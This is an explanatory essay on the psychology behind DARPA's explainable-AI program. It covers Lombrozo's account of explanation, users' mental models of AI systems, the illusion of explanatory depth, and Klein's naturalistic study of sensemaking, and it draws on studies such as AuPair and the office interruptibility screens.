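# Psychological theories of explanation in DARPA's explainable AI program

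## What did DARPA ask its psychologists to supply?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems whose outputs people can understand. Engineers either build a system so that its reasons can be inspected or add tools that supply reasons afterwards. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense, ran a program called XAI from 2017 to 2021. DARPA paid eleven technical teams to build such systems. It also paid one team of psychologists, because it counted "the psychological requirements for effective explanations" among the problems the program had to solve.

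DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The agency traced the problem to AI's own success. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print the steps they had taken. Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, could show a physician the rules behind its advice in English. But these programs cost too much to build and could not handle real-world complexity. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to data and develops its own internal representations, overtook them. Such models perform better, but their users cannot follow how they reach a result.

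Users had wanted reasons even from the readable programs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the psychology team's literature survey, cites a ranking of fifteen abilities wanted in medical diagnosis programs. Explaining decisions to physicians ranked first, and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth.

DARPA saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep neural networks the most accurate but hardest to explain, and decision trees less accurate but easy to follow branch by branch. Its officials illustrated this with a graph they labelled notional, meaning that it showed what they expected and was not based on measurements. They hoped to improve explainability without giving up performance, and suggested three approaches. A team could alter a deep network so that it learned features people can name, choose a kind of model that is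 readable from the start, or treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs.

The explanations were for end users, who depend on a system's decisions but did not build it. One of DARPA's two examples was an intelligence analyst who must decide which recommendations to pursue from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data and produces many false alarms. The other was a test operator who must work out how to use a new autonomous system in later missions. David Gunning, the program manager, briefed prospective bidders the day after the call went out. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) lists six questions the user has for the machine: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked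 Questions* (2016) adds that the user is an expert in the subject matter but not in AI.

### Eleven technical teams, one psychology team and an evaluator

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) say the program was formulated in 2015. Work began in May 2017, and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how it was organized two years later. Under Technical Area 1, eleven teams each built a learning system and an interface to explain it. Universities led seven of them (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers), and Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the others. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. Under Technical Area 2, one team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied explanation itself.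 The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator, and DARPA took no bids for that role.

DARPA planned two phases. For the first eighteen months, the technical teams would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. For the remaining thirty, they would compete on common problems set by the evaluator. Gunning told bidders to expect each technical team to cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. He gave no figure for the psychology team. He called its work primarily theoretical and expected the team to come mainly from universities.

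### Four duties and three deadlines

DARPA asked its psychologists to do four things. The first was to summarize current psychological theories of explanation in a form the technical teams and the evaluator could use, with recommendations if they thought some theories more useful than others. The second was to develop from those theories a computational model of explanation, a program that could predict how effective a given explanation would be. The last two were to advise the technical teams on what an effective explanation requires and the evaluator on how to measure effectiveness.

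An interim draft of the summary was due after six months, the final version after twelve, and the computational model after twenty-four. In each year of the second phase, the team also had to show that the model could predict how well the technical teams' explanations performed. At the end, it had to hand over the software.

These dates seem to fit poorly with the technical teams' schedule. Bidders for Technical Area 1 had to describe their explanation interfaces in proposals due on 1 November 2016, before DARPA had hired any psychologists. They then had to demonstrate systems at months 6 and 12 and undergo a first evaluation in months 14 to 16. They would therefore receive the final summary of the theories about two months before that evaluation, and the computational model well after it. The psychologists could give advice in conversation sooner, which may be why DARPA made consultation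 a separate duty in the contract.

The psychologists would also have to test the model themselves. DARPA asked bidders to say how they would check it against the technical teams' results, and Gunning noted on his slides that the government evaluator would not evaluate the psychology team's models. The model was at first called "computational", but by 2019 the schedule that Gunning and Aha printed had the team developing a "theoretical" model.

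In its answers to bidders, DARPA narrowed the psychology further. It included research on how explanations create trust but excluded the general problem of trust between people and machines. The technical teams would need psychological expertise to design their interfaces, while the psychology team would need more theoretical expertise. DARPA did not require anyone to tailor explanations to what a particular user knew. One bidder asked whether the goodness of an explanation depends on what the person already knows and accepts, and whether the evaluations would include different levels of expertise. DARPA answered no, because it did not consider variation in users' knowledge critical to the program.

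Holding the user constant is a defensible way to keep an experiment manageable, since the evaluator could recruit people of average expertise and compare systems on equal terms. But the first deliverable contradicted it as psychology. Mueller and colleagues concluded that whether a text or diagram explains anything depends on how it interacts with the learner's knowledge, beliefs, goals and situation, and is not a property of the material itself. If they are right, a program that holds the user constant can learn which explanations work for that user but little about anyone else.

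### Lombrozo on what explanations are for

Tania Lombrozo was the only psychologist of explanation whom DARPA cited on the theory. It cited her 2006 article on the structure and function of explanations and her 2012 handbook chapter on explanation and abductive inference. Abductive inference is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it, as a physician reasons from symptoms to a disease.

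According to Mueller and colleagues, Lombrozo holds that an explanation relates an event to general principles and to its causes, and that people seek explanations because these help them diagnose a situation, anticipate what will happen next and justify a decision. Explaining also helps learners form categories and generalize from one case to others, and it guides discovery by suggesting where to look. Explanation is thus part of reasoning and learning rather than a report delivered afterward. This account suits DARPA's purpose, since the agency wanted users who could foresee when a system would fail, and Lombrozo includes anticipating events among the uses of explanation.

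The same research also gave reasons for worry. Lombrozo and her collaborators found that people prefer simple, broad explanations, overestimate the likelihood of events that would make a simple explanation true, and demand disproportionately more evidence before they accept a complex one. People also judge explanations to be good when their reasoning has gaps. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that explanations can impair learning when they do not encourage the learner to discover patterns, and Mueller and colleagues warn that understanding the broad pattern can hide the exceptions. The exceptions matter most to an analyst because they are the cases in which the algorithm raises a false alarm. DARPA's program could have tested whether a neat explanation of an AI system makes its user worse at catching such cases, and the literature it cited gave some reason to expect that it would.

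### The team

DARPA had pointed to the experimental study of explanation, but most of the people it hired were known for other work. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists the group as himself, Robert Hoffman of the Florida institute, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition, and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Abigail Emrey, also of the Florida institute, co-wrote the literature review. Gunning and Aha describe the project under the heading of naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty.

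Klein had developed, with Brian Moon and Hoffman, an account of how people make sense of confusing situations, and had helped write a set of rules for machines meant to work as team members. Hoffman had studied expertise, how people trust and mistrust computers, and concept mapping, a technique in which experts set out what they know as a network of linked propositions. Mueller had worked with Klein on a method for writing instructional material that explains AI systems to their users, and with Sara Tan on why mistaken beliefs that support one another are hard to change.

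William Clancey brought experience from the earlier attempt at explanation in AI. He had worked on Mycin's successors, including GUIDON, a program that used Mycin's medical rules to teach students. As early as 1981 he had argued that the user of such a program needs a mental model of its rule base, meaning an internal picture of how it works. His influence shows in the literature review, where a history of explanation systems since the 1970s takes up more than a quarter of the main text.

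### The literature review and its verdict

The team issued a first version of the review in February 2018, nine months into the program, and an enlarged one in February 2019. Mueller and colleagues cover philosophy of science, several branches of psychology, linguistics, research on teams, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and computer science. The 2019 version added a section on studies in which people tried out AI systems that give explanations.

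The team's figures for how many sources they used differ. In the 2019 preface they report nearly 200 additions. Hoffman (2019), in the October slides *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, gives 591 sources "then 152 more", for a total of 743. Using the preface's figure for the additions would bring the total to just under 800, and neither document reconciles the two. The method was informal. At least one member of the team read many of the articles in detail, and the team aimed to produce a compendium that draws out key ideas across publications. They call it selective, and their account of its scope gives no search terms or inclusion criteria. Readers can treat it as expert judgment about a very large literature, but it was not a systematic count of findings for and against each claim.

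They extracted a list of hypotheses and sorted them into seven categories. The table shows a small part of the list.

| Category of hypothesis | An example from Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Types of explanation | An explanation may concern mechanisms, purposes, human goals or the features of a category |
| Relation to other reasoning | The search for an explanation guides what information people look for |
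| Relation to learning | Explanations draw on prior knowledge and so help people to form mental models |
| Value and uses | Being able to explain a possible future raises people's confidence in their understanding |
| Features of good explanations | People judge an explanation good if it bears on their context and goals |
| Limitations | The wording of a "why" question biases which causes people think of |
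| Individual differences | Some people are content with a superficial explanation and others keep asking |

DARPA's psychologists wrote that, strictly speaking, there are "no comprehensive theories of explanation in psychology", by which they meant well-formed theories that make strong predictions. Psychologists had borrowed many of their hypotheses from philosophy and computer science, and their experiments had supported many of them. But the hypotheses mostly do not make different predictions, so an experiment that supports one seldom counts against another.

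This was a problem for the second of DARPA's four requests. The agency had asked for a summary of current theories and then for a program built from them. A hypothesis such as "people prefer explanations that refer to a single cause" gives the direction of an effect. To predict whether explanation A will serve an analyst better than explanation B, a modeler also needs to know how large the effect is and when it holds. The list gives little help with when effects hold. It includes a preference for simple explanations, but also a finding by Klein and colleagues that people tend to prefer complex ones when they can see and compare both. The two can be reconciled by specifying the conditions under which each applies, but nobody had done so for users of AI.

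The closest things to theories were four flow diagrams. Johnson and Johnson had drawn one from transcripts of experts explaining statistics to novices, and Krull and Anderson had drawn one of how a person explains an event to himself. Klein's group had diagrammed sensemaking, and Pirolli and Card had diagrammed how intelligence analysts, the users DARPA had in mind, search for information. Mueller and colleagues noted that AI researchers have historically treated such diagrams as first sketches of a program, and that Krull and Anderson do not specify the steps where the hard work of explaining takes place.

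The verdict came with a warning that most of the experiments used either college students solving simplified problems in a laboratory or schoolchildren in studies of cognitive development. Researchers often generalize from these groups to "people", and from small reasoning tasks to the understanding of complex computer systems. DARPA's user, by contrast, was a professional with years of experience in the domain who had to judge a complicated machine.

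Mueller and colleagues describe one exception, a test of a program called SHERLOCK that taught technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. The test used real workers and realistic problems. Apprentices with three years' experience trained on SHERLOCK for about 25 hours and then outperformed practitioners with ten years or more. But the apprentices had to understand the circuit, and the researcher who ran the test attributed the gain to learning by doing in lifelike scenarios. The test is therefore poor evidence on how to explain an AI system to the person who relies on it.

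### Local and global, explanation and justification

The review's distinction between local and global explanations recurs in almost everything written about the program. A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, the Raytheon BBN team's system offered explanations of the form "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars", which apply to a single picture. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. For the same system, it would describe the kinds of feature the system relies on across all pictures and the conditions in which it tends to go wrong.

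Mueller and colleagues think users want global explanations while learning a system and local ones when it does something specific during use. A global account may help a person make sense of individual cases, but Mueller and colleagues regard it as unproven that enough individual cases add up to a global understanding. Local explanation has some support from a 1987 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, in which participants used a program that recommended tests to work out which factory had polluted a river. Those who could ask why the program had made a recommendation performed better, and continued to do so on later trials without its help. DARPA wanted both kinds of explanation and ranked them by difficulty, with explaining single decisions as the basic capability and describing the model's overall strengths and weaknesses as a more advanced one.

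The other distinction is between explanation and justification. An explanation helps the user understand how the system reached an output, while a justification is an argument that the output, or the system's design, is right and should be accepted. The review's example of a justification is the assurance that a medical program draws on the best physicians in the country. That might well persuade a doctor to follow the program's advice, but the doctor still wouldn't know how the program works or when to overrule it.

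Mueller and colleagues do not distinguish explanation from justification consistently. At one point they pair "global explanation" with "local justification", as if this distinction were the same as the one between global and local, and elsewhere they allow that a justification may be a kind of explanation. Keeping the two distinctions separate is clearer, since the remark about the best physicians justifies an entire system and the remark about handlebars explains a single output. The older medical programs show that users can need both explanation and justification. Mycin had a rule that an infected patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The program explained its conclusion by displaying the rule, but its model of disease did not include the reason living there makes a fungal infection likely, so it could not justify the rule to a physician who doubted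 it.

DARPA's officials wanted explanation in this sense but sometimes described justification. They told bidders that an explanation need not persuade the user that it is correct, only give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. But in the evaluation framework on Gunning's slides from the same month, the system gives the user an explanation that "justifies its recommendation, decision, or action". The difference matters most when the machine is wrong. An analyst looking at a false alarm is better off with an explanation that exposes the mistake than with a good argument for believing the alarm.

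## What does it take for a user to understand an AI system?

An analyst who wants to catch a system's mistakes needs a mental model of it, the internal picture that Clancey wanted users of earlier programs to have. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry small-scale mental models of the world and try out actions on them before acting. He compared these to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but moves as the tide does. Such a model has to match its object only in the respects that matter for the prediction. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on the idea in *Mental Models* (1983). Someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup can picture the table and see that the fork is left of the cup, without applying a rule of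 logic.

In the 1980s researchers studied the mental models people form of machines. Donald Norman watched people use pocket calculators and noticed that many pressed the clear key several times when once would do, because they were unsure what the machine still held in memory. Willett Kempton studied how householders understand their thermostats. Some thought the dial worked like an accelerator, so that a higher setting would warm the house faster. A simple thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, so the room warms at the same rate whatever the setting. The accelerator theory is still correct in many ways, since a higher setting does burn more fuel, and people can rely on it for years.

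*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models from structural ones. A functional model lets someone use a machine, and a structural model also covers how and why it works. A person with only a functional model of a computer can use it every day without knowing what to do when it won't start.

DARPA's psychology team treats a user's mental model of an AI system as the knowledge that lets the user interpret what the system does, predict what it will do next, mentally simulate it, and know its limits. Knowing the limits is especially important with machine learning, because a system can do very well on one kind of input and badly on another without any outward sign of the change. Hoffman said in a 2019 talk that an explainable system must help users identify its boundary conditions, and that this is how they come to trust and rely on it appropriately.

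### What a boundary is worth

In an invented example, a system labels 200 images, half taken by day and half at night. It gets 90 of the 100 daytime images right and 60 of the 100 night images. A person working alone gets 80 of 100 right in either condition. For each image, the person either accepts the system's answer or gives their own.

| What the user believes | What the user does | Right by day | Right at night | Total of 200 |
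|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is always worth following | Accepts every answer | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| The system is right 75 percent of the time | Never uses it | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| The system is good by day and weak at night | Accepts its answers by day only | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| The system is good at night and weak by day | Accepts its answers at night only | 80 | 60 | 140 |

The user who knows that the system's average accuracy is 75 percent sensibly ignores it, because they score 80 percent on their own, and so gains nothing from it. The user who knows the split gets ten more images right. An engineer would have to raise the system's average accuracy from 75 to 85 percent for a user who accepts all its answers to do as well. The user who has the boundary the wrong way round does worst, getting 20 fewer images right than a person working alone.

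Knowing that the system is weak at night helps the user in this example because the user can see whether a picture was taken at night. If the system failed on pictures from one faulty camera, and nothing in a picture showed which camera had taken it, knowing about the fault would not help anyone decide which answers to accept. The user in the example also doesn't need to know why the system is weak at night, but the reason becomes useful at dusk or in fog. Someone who knows that the system depends on color can guess that both conditions will hurt it, while someone who knows only that it works well by day and badly at night has no basis for a guess.

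### Teaching people how a music recommender works

Kulesza and colleagues tested whether a structural model helps people control a system. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Only one of the 62 participants reported any familiarity with computer science. All of them had a 15-minute tutorial on using the program. Thirty, chosen at random, received another 15 minutes of instruction on how AuPair works internally, including how it uses the words people write about artists to judge which artists are similar.

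The listeners then used AuPair as they liked for five days. At the start and the end, they answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best bring a station closer to some goal, and for each one they reported how many options they could rule out. Kulesza and colleagues weighted each answer by this measure of confidence, so scores could range from −24, for someone always sure and always wrong, to +24.

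The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on understanding of the program on the first day (p = .004) and the fifth (p < .001), and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The other listeners did not learn how the program worked from five days of use, but they became more confident that they understood it. Their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while the first group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. By the end, both groups felt about equally well informed, although the group with the longer tutorial still understood the program better.

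The evidence that sounder mental models led to better results is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The trained group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists (p = .129), and the soundness of a person's final mental model did not predict satisfaction either. However, listeners whose mental model scores rose most over the five days thought their effort was more worthwhile (p = .041) and liked their playlists more, though the second result fell just short of significance (p = .053). Improvement accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the first rating and 6 percent in the second. Improvement was not assigned, so listeners who enjoyed tinkering may simply have learned more and liked the result. Kulesza and colleagues answer that improvement went with more adjusting only among trained listeners (r = .39, against .01 in the other group). But that would also be true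 if keen listeners learned from tinkering once a tutorial had given them something to build on.

Some of the dissatisfaction came from listeners who wanted music that AuPair did not have. Its library covered just over 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 at the commercial service Pandora, and no amount of steering could have produced music outside it. One listener called the system excellent and asked for more music, which suggests a better grasp of the program's limits than the comprehension questions were designed to measure.

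### Six weeks outside a manager's door

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, studied how mental models formed in an office. DARPA helped to fund the study ten years before its XAI program began. The researchers put screens outside the doors of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed, on a scale from red to green, how willing the manager probably was to be interrupted. The estimates came from statistical models trained on three months of the managers' hourly reports and on signals such as sound in the room and keyboard activity. In one of the two buildings, the screens also listed up to three of the signals that most affected the current estimate. Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight of the managers' staff five times, including once before the screens went up.

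The eight participants formed four theories of how the system worked. Three thought it compared the manager's present activity with an average from the past, which is close to the truth. Two thought it tried to recognize activities from a ranked list, and two thought it followed a chain of yes-or-no rules. One believed that the manager set the color by hand from inside the office. These theories hardly changed in six weeks, but the participants' lists of what the system could sense grew shorter. The number of signals they named correctly stayed at about two, so the lists became more accurate mainly because they dropped wrong guesses, though they dropped some right ones too. One participant ruled out sound, which the system did use, because she had held a conversation in her manager's office and seen no change on the screen.

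Naming the signals on the screen made no measurable difference. People who learned of a signal from the screen had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview, except when the signal was sound. Each display was a local explanation, and weeks of them did not give people a global one. A study of eight people in one department cannot establish how often this happens, but the result supports the psychology team's doubt that users can build a general picture from single cases.

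The staff discovered the system's worst limitation themselves. They often complained that it could not detect whether anyone was in the room, so an empty office might show green. The models had matched the managers' reports with 94 to 98 percent accuracy in testing, but that figure did not cover this failure, which mattered to a person deciding whether to walk down the hall. Staff rated their agreement with the screens at only 2.75 out of 5 on average, and respondents said they had relied on the screen in only nine of 43 surveys completed at the doors.

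### Knowledge shields

The participant who believed the manager controlled the screen manually could explain contrary evidence. When an interviewer asked why the screen might show red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing and not yet pressed the key. The participant also saw the named signals, but took them as reasons the manager was giving for the color she had chosen.

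Paul Feltovich, Rand Spiro and Richard Coulson saw medical students who misunderstood how the heart and circulation work explain away contrary evidence. They called the students' arguments knowledge shields. A student might dismiss an awkward case as an exception, or insist that it amounted to what they already believed.

Shields are hard to overcome because each argument is reasonable on its own. For example, people do forget to change signs. The office already had ceramic door tags, green on one side and red on the other, that managers were supposed to turn by hand. The practice had lapsed partly because keeping the tags accurate took diligence. Tullio and colleagues had modeled their screens on these tags, which may have made the remote-control theory seem more natural.

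Neville Moray had described a related effect, cognitive lockup, in which expert operators faced with a fault fit the new behavior into their existing model instead of revising it. Tullio and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since their participants were not experts and several had little confidence in their own theories. They suspect that the screens gave information at too low a level, naming inputs without showing how the system had learned to combine them. To get users to abandon the remote-control theory, a designer would need to show them something that a manager with a remote control could not have done.

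### Feeling that one understands

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how deeply they understand how things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. A later estimate from two of the original studies puts the drop at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49).

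The illusion of explanatory depth is mostly about mechanisms. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that it was absent for procedures such as cooking and much weaker for facts and narratives. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found it for devices in children in the second and fourth grades. One explanation is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Similarly, "I understand how it works" can mean knowing how to use a thing or knowing its mechanism.

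Expertise may not protect DARPA's professional user from the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday ones. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 students and found that a heavier mental load did not directly increase the illusion. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory task that imposed the load showed a larger illusion. This slightly supports the worry that a busy analyst is a poor judge of their own understanding.

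*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. Part of the drop may therefore be general humility after a hard task. If users rate their understanding of an AI system lower after trying to explain it, that does not pinpoint a gap in their knowledge of the system.

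### Getting a mental model out of someone's head

If people cannot reliably report how well they understand a system, researchers need other ways to find out. Mueller and colleagues thought the most promising combination of methods was to have people predict the AI's decisions and interview them afterward.

Prediction tasks test what people can do with a model, regardless of what they claim about it, but a crude task can miss the knowledge that matters. In the invented example, suppose an experimenter asks two users to predict, for each image, whether the system will be right. The first user, who knows only the system's average accuracy, says "right" every time and scores 150 out of 200. The second user, who knows the system is less accurate at night, also does best to say "right" every time, because even at night the system is right more often than wrong. They get the same score, although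 the second user will get ten more images right at work. To detect the difference, the experimenter would have to ask how likely the system is to be right. The first user would then answer 75 percent for every image, while the second would answer 90 percent by day and 60 percent at night.

People can also predict correctly from a false model. A screen would turn red during a phone call whether a manager used a remote control or the system detected the call with a microphone, so a prediction test might well have missed users' belief in the remote control. Tullio and colleagues discovered that belief by asking users.

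Interviews also have weaknesses. Norman warned that asking people about their models is less reliable than studying them while they solve problems. Tullio and colleagues therefore tied their questions to particular visits to a manager's door. Some people cannot put what they know into words. Christine Borgman, who trained people on an information retrieval system in the 1980s, found that they could describe how to do a task more easily than they could describe the system. Others may make up a theory on the spot to please the interviewer. Tullio and colleagues take the stability of their participants' accounts as a sign that the interviews were reliable, but a person might also repeat last week's answer to be consistent.

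Drawing a diagram makes people decide how the parts connect, and many who try to draw something as familiar as a bicycle find that they cannot place the chain. But boxes and arrows are poor at showing degree, such as how much worse a system performs as the light fades. When the researcher does the drawing, the participant may also approve a version tidier than what they had in mind.

Users can state the limits they know of in a concept map, a method Hoffman had studied. For instance, they can note that a system learned mostly from daytime pictures. The map does not show whether they could predict what the system would do with a new case, and drawing a good one takes time and practice. Researchers usually score a map by comparing it with an expert's, but no expert can supply a complete map of a deep neural network.

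### Gist or mechanism?

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), challenges the idea that most users need to know how a system works. It distinguishes an explanation, which describes how an algorithm produced its output, from an interpretation, which gives the output's meaning in light of the user's goals. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

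Broniatowski relies on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making in which people store a stimulus in two forms at once. From a rain forecast, they may keep both the exact probability (the verbatim representation) and a gist such as "essentially no chance of rain". They decide mainly from the gist, and experts also prefer to rely on meaning rather than detail. He concludes that an interpretable system should give no more detail than a consequential decision requires, and that explanations of how the system works mostly suit technical people who have to repair or improve it. He also thinks designers should tailor output to different kinds of users, although DARPA had ruled this out as a requirement.

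Much of this is compatible with the psychology team's position. In the invented example, the gist "good by day, weak at night" is as useful as ten images. Hoffman wanted a system to identify the minimum information its user needs, which is close to Broniatowski's rule about detail. Research on lay knowledge also favors Broniatowski. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes people's grasp of mechanisms as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that working scientists may not be so different. A designer who requires every user to understand a system's mechanism in detail is therefore asking for a kind of knowledge that people rarely have about anything.

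The two positions conflict when the output is wrong. In one of Broniatowski's own examples, a beachgoer without technical training sees a low predicted chance of rain, takes it to mean essentially no chance, and goes to the beach. A person who knows both meteorology and data science looks at the model's coefficients, sees signs of an approaching cold front, and makes other plans. The gist of a mistaken output is also mistaken, and only the person who could examine the model had grounds for doubt. Unlike a driver, who can leave the mechanism to a mechanic, DARPA's analyst has to decide on the spot whether to believe the machine, so the psychology team's broader requirement suits that job better. Broniatowski's standard may be enough for someone who only acts on a system's outputs and never has to overrule them. He argues mostly from experiments on how people take in numbers and texts, so it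 is still unclear where to draw the line between these two kinds of user.

The mechanism also does not need to be detailed. "It has learned from her past weeks what a busy hour looks like" gives only the gist of how the door screens worked, but it would have ruled out the remote control, and the staff could probably have remembered it more easily than a list of sensors.

### Chatbots

Tullio and colleagues froze their system after its training so that it would not change while participants were learning about it. People who use today's chatbots don't have this help, because companies often replace the large language model (LLM) that a chatbot runs on. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text from a huge body of writing. A chatbot also handles questions on almost any subject, so its user has to learn many limits, and some will change with the next version.

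Users' mental models of chatbots affect how they react to failures. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of LLMs, treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny and frightening. On this account, the novices lacked a mental model that could explain the strange answer. But a knowledge shield also explains away strange answers. An experienced user who dismisses every odd reply as an error may never ask which kinds of question produce them, and so never learn where the system becomes unreliable.

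People also form beliefs about LLMs from what others tell them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people videos about LLMs and then asked to what extent LLMs can, for example, have intentions or remember things. Presenting LLMs as companions changed the answers. A follow-up with 604 people replicated this. In that study, the videos also affected how much people relied on an LLM's answers to factual questions, in a way that Chen and colleagues call nuanced.

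Designers can also adapt the system to what its users expect. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2025) studied this approach with a dialog agent, a program that helps people complete a task through conversation. Its 2024 preprint, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, reported that more accurate mental models generally led to more successful conversations. Adapting the agent could spare its users some learning, but it would not show them where the agent's answers become unreliable.

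The illusion of explanatory depth may be growing. A 2026 essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argues that people come to feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one when they believe the source is an authority. The essay includes no user study, but Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could test its claims by having people rate their understanding of a topic after reading a chatbot's account of it, write out the mechanism without help, and then rate themselves again.

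## How do people explain complicated things in real work?

The staff who theorized about their managers' door screens had no teacher. They noticed something odd on the way down the hall, came up with an explanation, and mostly kept it for six weeks. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, the field in which Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman had become known, study this sort of thinking where it occurs, usually among people whose jobs depend on it. The psychology team took the same approach in its research for DARPA, collecting cases of people explaining things and looking for the process the cases had in common.

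### Interviews with fire commanders

In the 1980s Klein and his coworkers asked experienced fire commanders how they chose between courses of action. Most described making no choice. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, and that brought a workable plan to mind. If there was time, they imagined carrying out the plan and changed whatever seemed likely to go wrong. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

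The interviewers used what they later called the critical decision method. They asked each person to describe one difficult incident in which the person's own skill had made a difference. They went through the incident again to establish the order of events and the decisions the person had to make, then returned to each decision to ask what the person had noticed and expected. Finally, they asked hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done.

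Klein retells one of these incidents in his book *Sources of Power* (1998). A lieutenant led his crew into a one-story house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed water on it twice, but it flared back up each time, and they retreated to the living room. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Under questioning, he recalled that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, and that a fire that hot should have been louder.

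A laboratory experiment would not have produced this story, which is partly why people in the field distrust laboratory tasks. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay for business readers, complains that experimenters give toy problems to unskilled students and label the students' thinking a bias whenever it yields a wrong answer. The essay accepts that these effects are real and that other laboratories reproduce them, but argues that the same habits of thought serve practitioners very well on problems they know.

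Experimenters studying explanation have mostly shown people two explanations and asked which they like more, according to the Psychonomic Society's *It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine*. In daily life, people seldom have a set of explanations to choose from and must come up with one. More natural material can also change the results. When Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate everyday explanations, the raters tended to give higher ratings to complex ones with several causes. This goes against the preference for simple explanations that Lombrozo found in the laboratory. It was also surprising because philosophers of science have long counted simplicity as a virtue, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*.

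Klein himself helped to identify a weak point in the naturalistic case. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for research on biases, agreed that experienced people's intuitions deserve trust only where the work has stable patterns and people get the feedback they need to learn them. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working, but an intelligence analyst who dismisses an alert may never find out whether it was a real threat. Years in the job may therefore not teach the analyst when to doubt the algorithm.

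### Data and frames

Klein, Moon and Hoffman built the Data/Frame model from studies of experts like the lieutenant. It describes sensemaking, the deliberate effort to understand a confusing situation. A frame is the person's current account of the situation, which may be a story, a map or a plan. The data are whatever the person notices and treats as relevant. A few observations suggest a frame, which then guides what the person looks for and what counts as odd.

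The lieutenant's first frame was a small kitchen fire. He based it on little evidence, perhaps only the flames and the layout of the house, but it led him to expect that water would knock the fire down and that the next room would be fairly cool. When their expectations hold, people elaborate the frame by adding detail. If the fire had died down, the lieutenant would have started thinking about where it might have spread.

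People question the frame when data surprise them. They may still preserve it by explaining the surprise away, and they are often right to, because instruments fail and witnesses make mistakes. The lieutenant's second attempt with the hose made sense if the first had delivered too little water. People use knowledge shields to preserve a frame in the same way.

People who stop trusting a frame may compare it with a rival or look for a new one. The lieutenant acted before doing either. He gave up the idea of a kitchen fire before he had another explanation, and learned of the basement only when the floor fell in. His case is encouraging for people who rely on AI systems, because a user can have good grounds to stop following a system before working out what is wrong with it.

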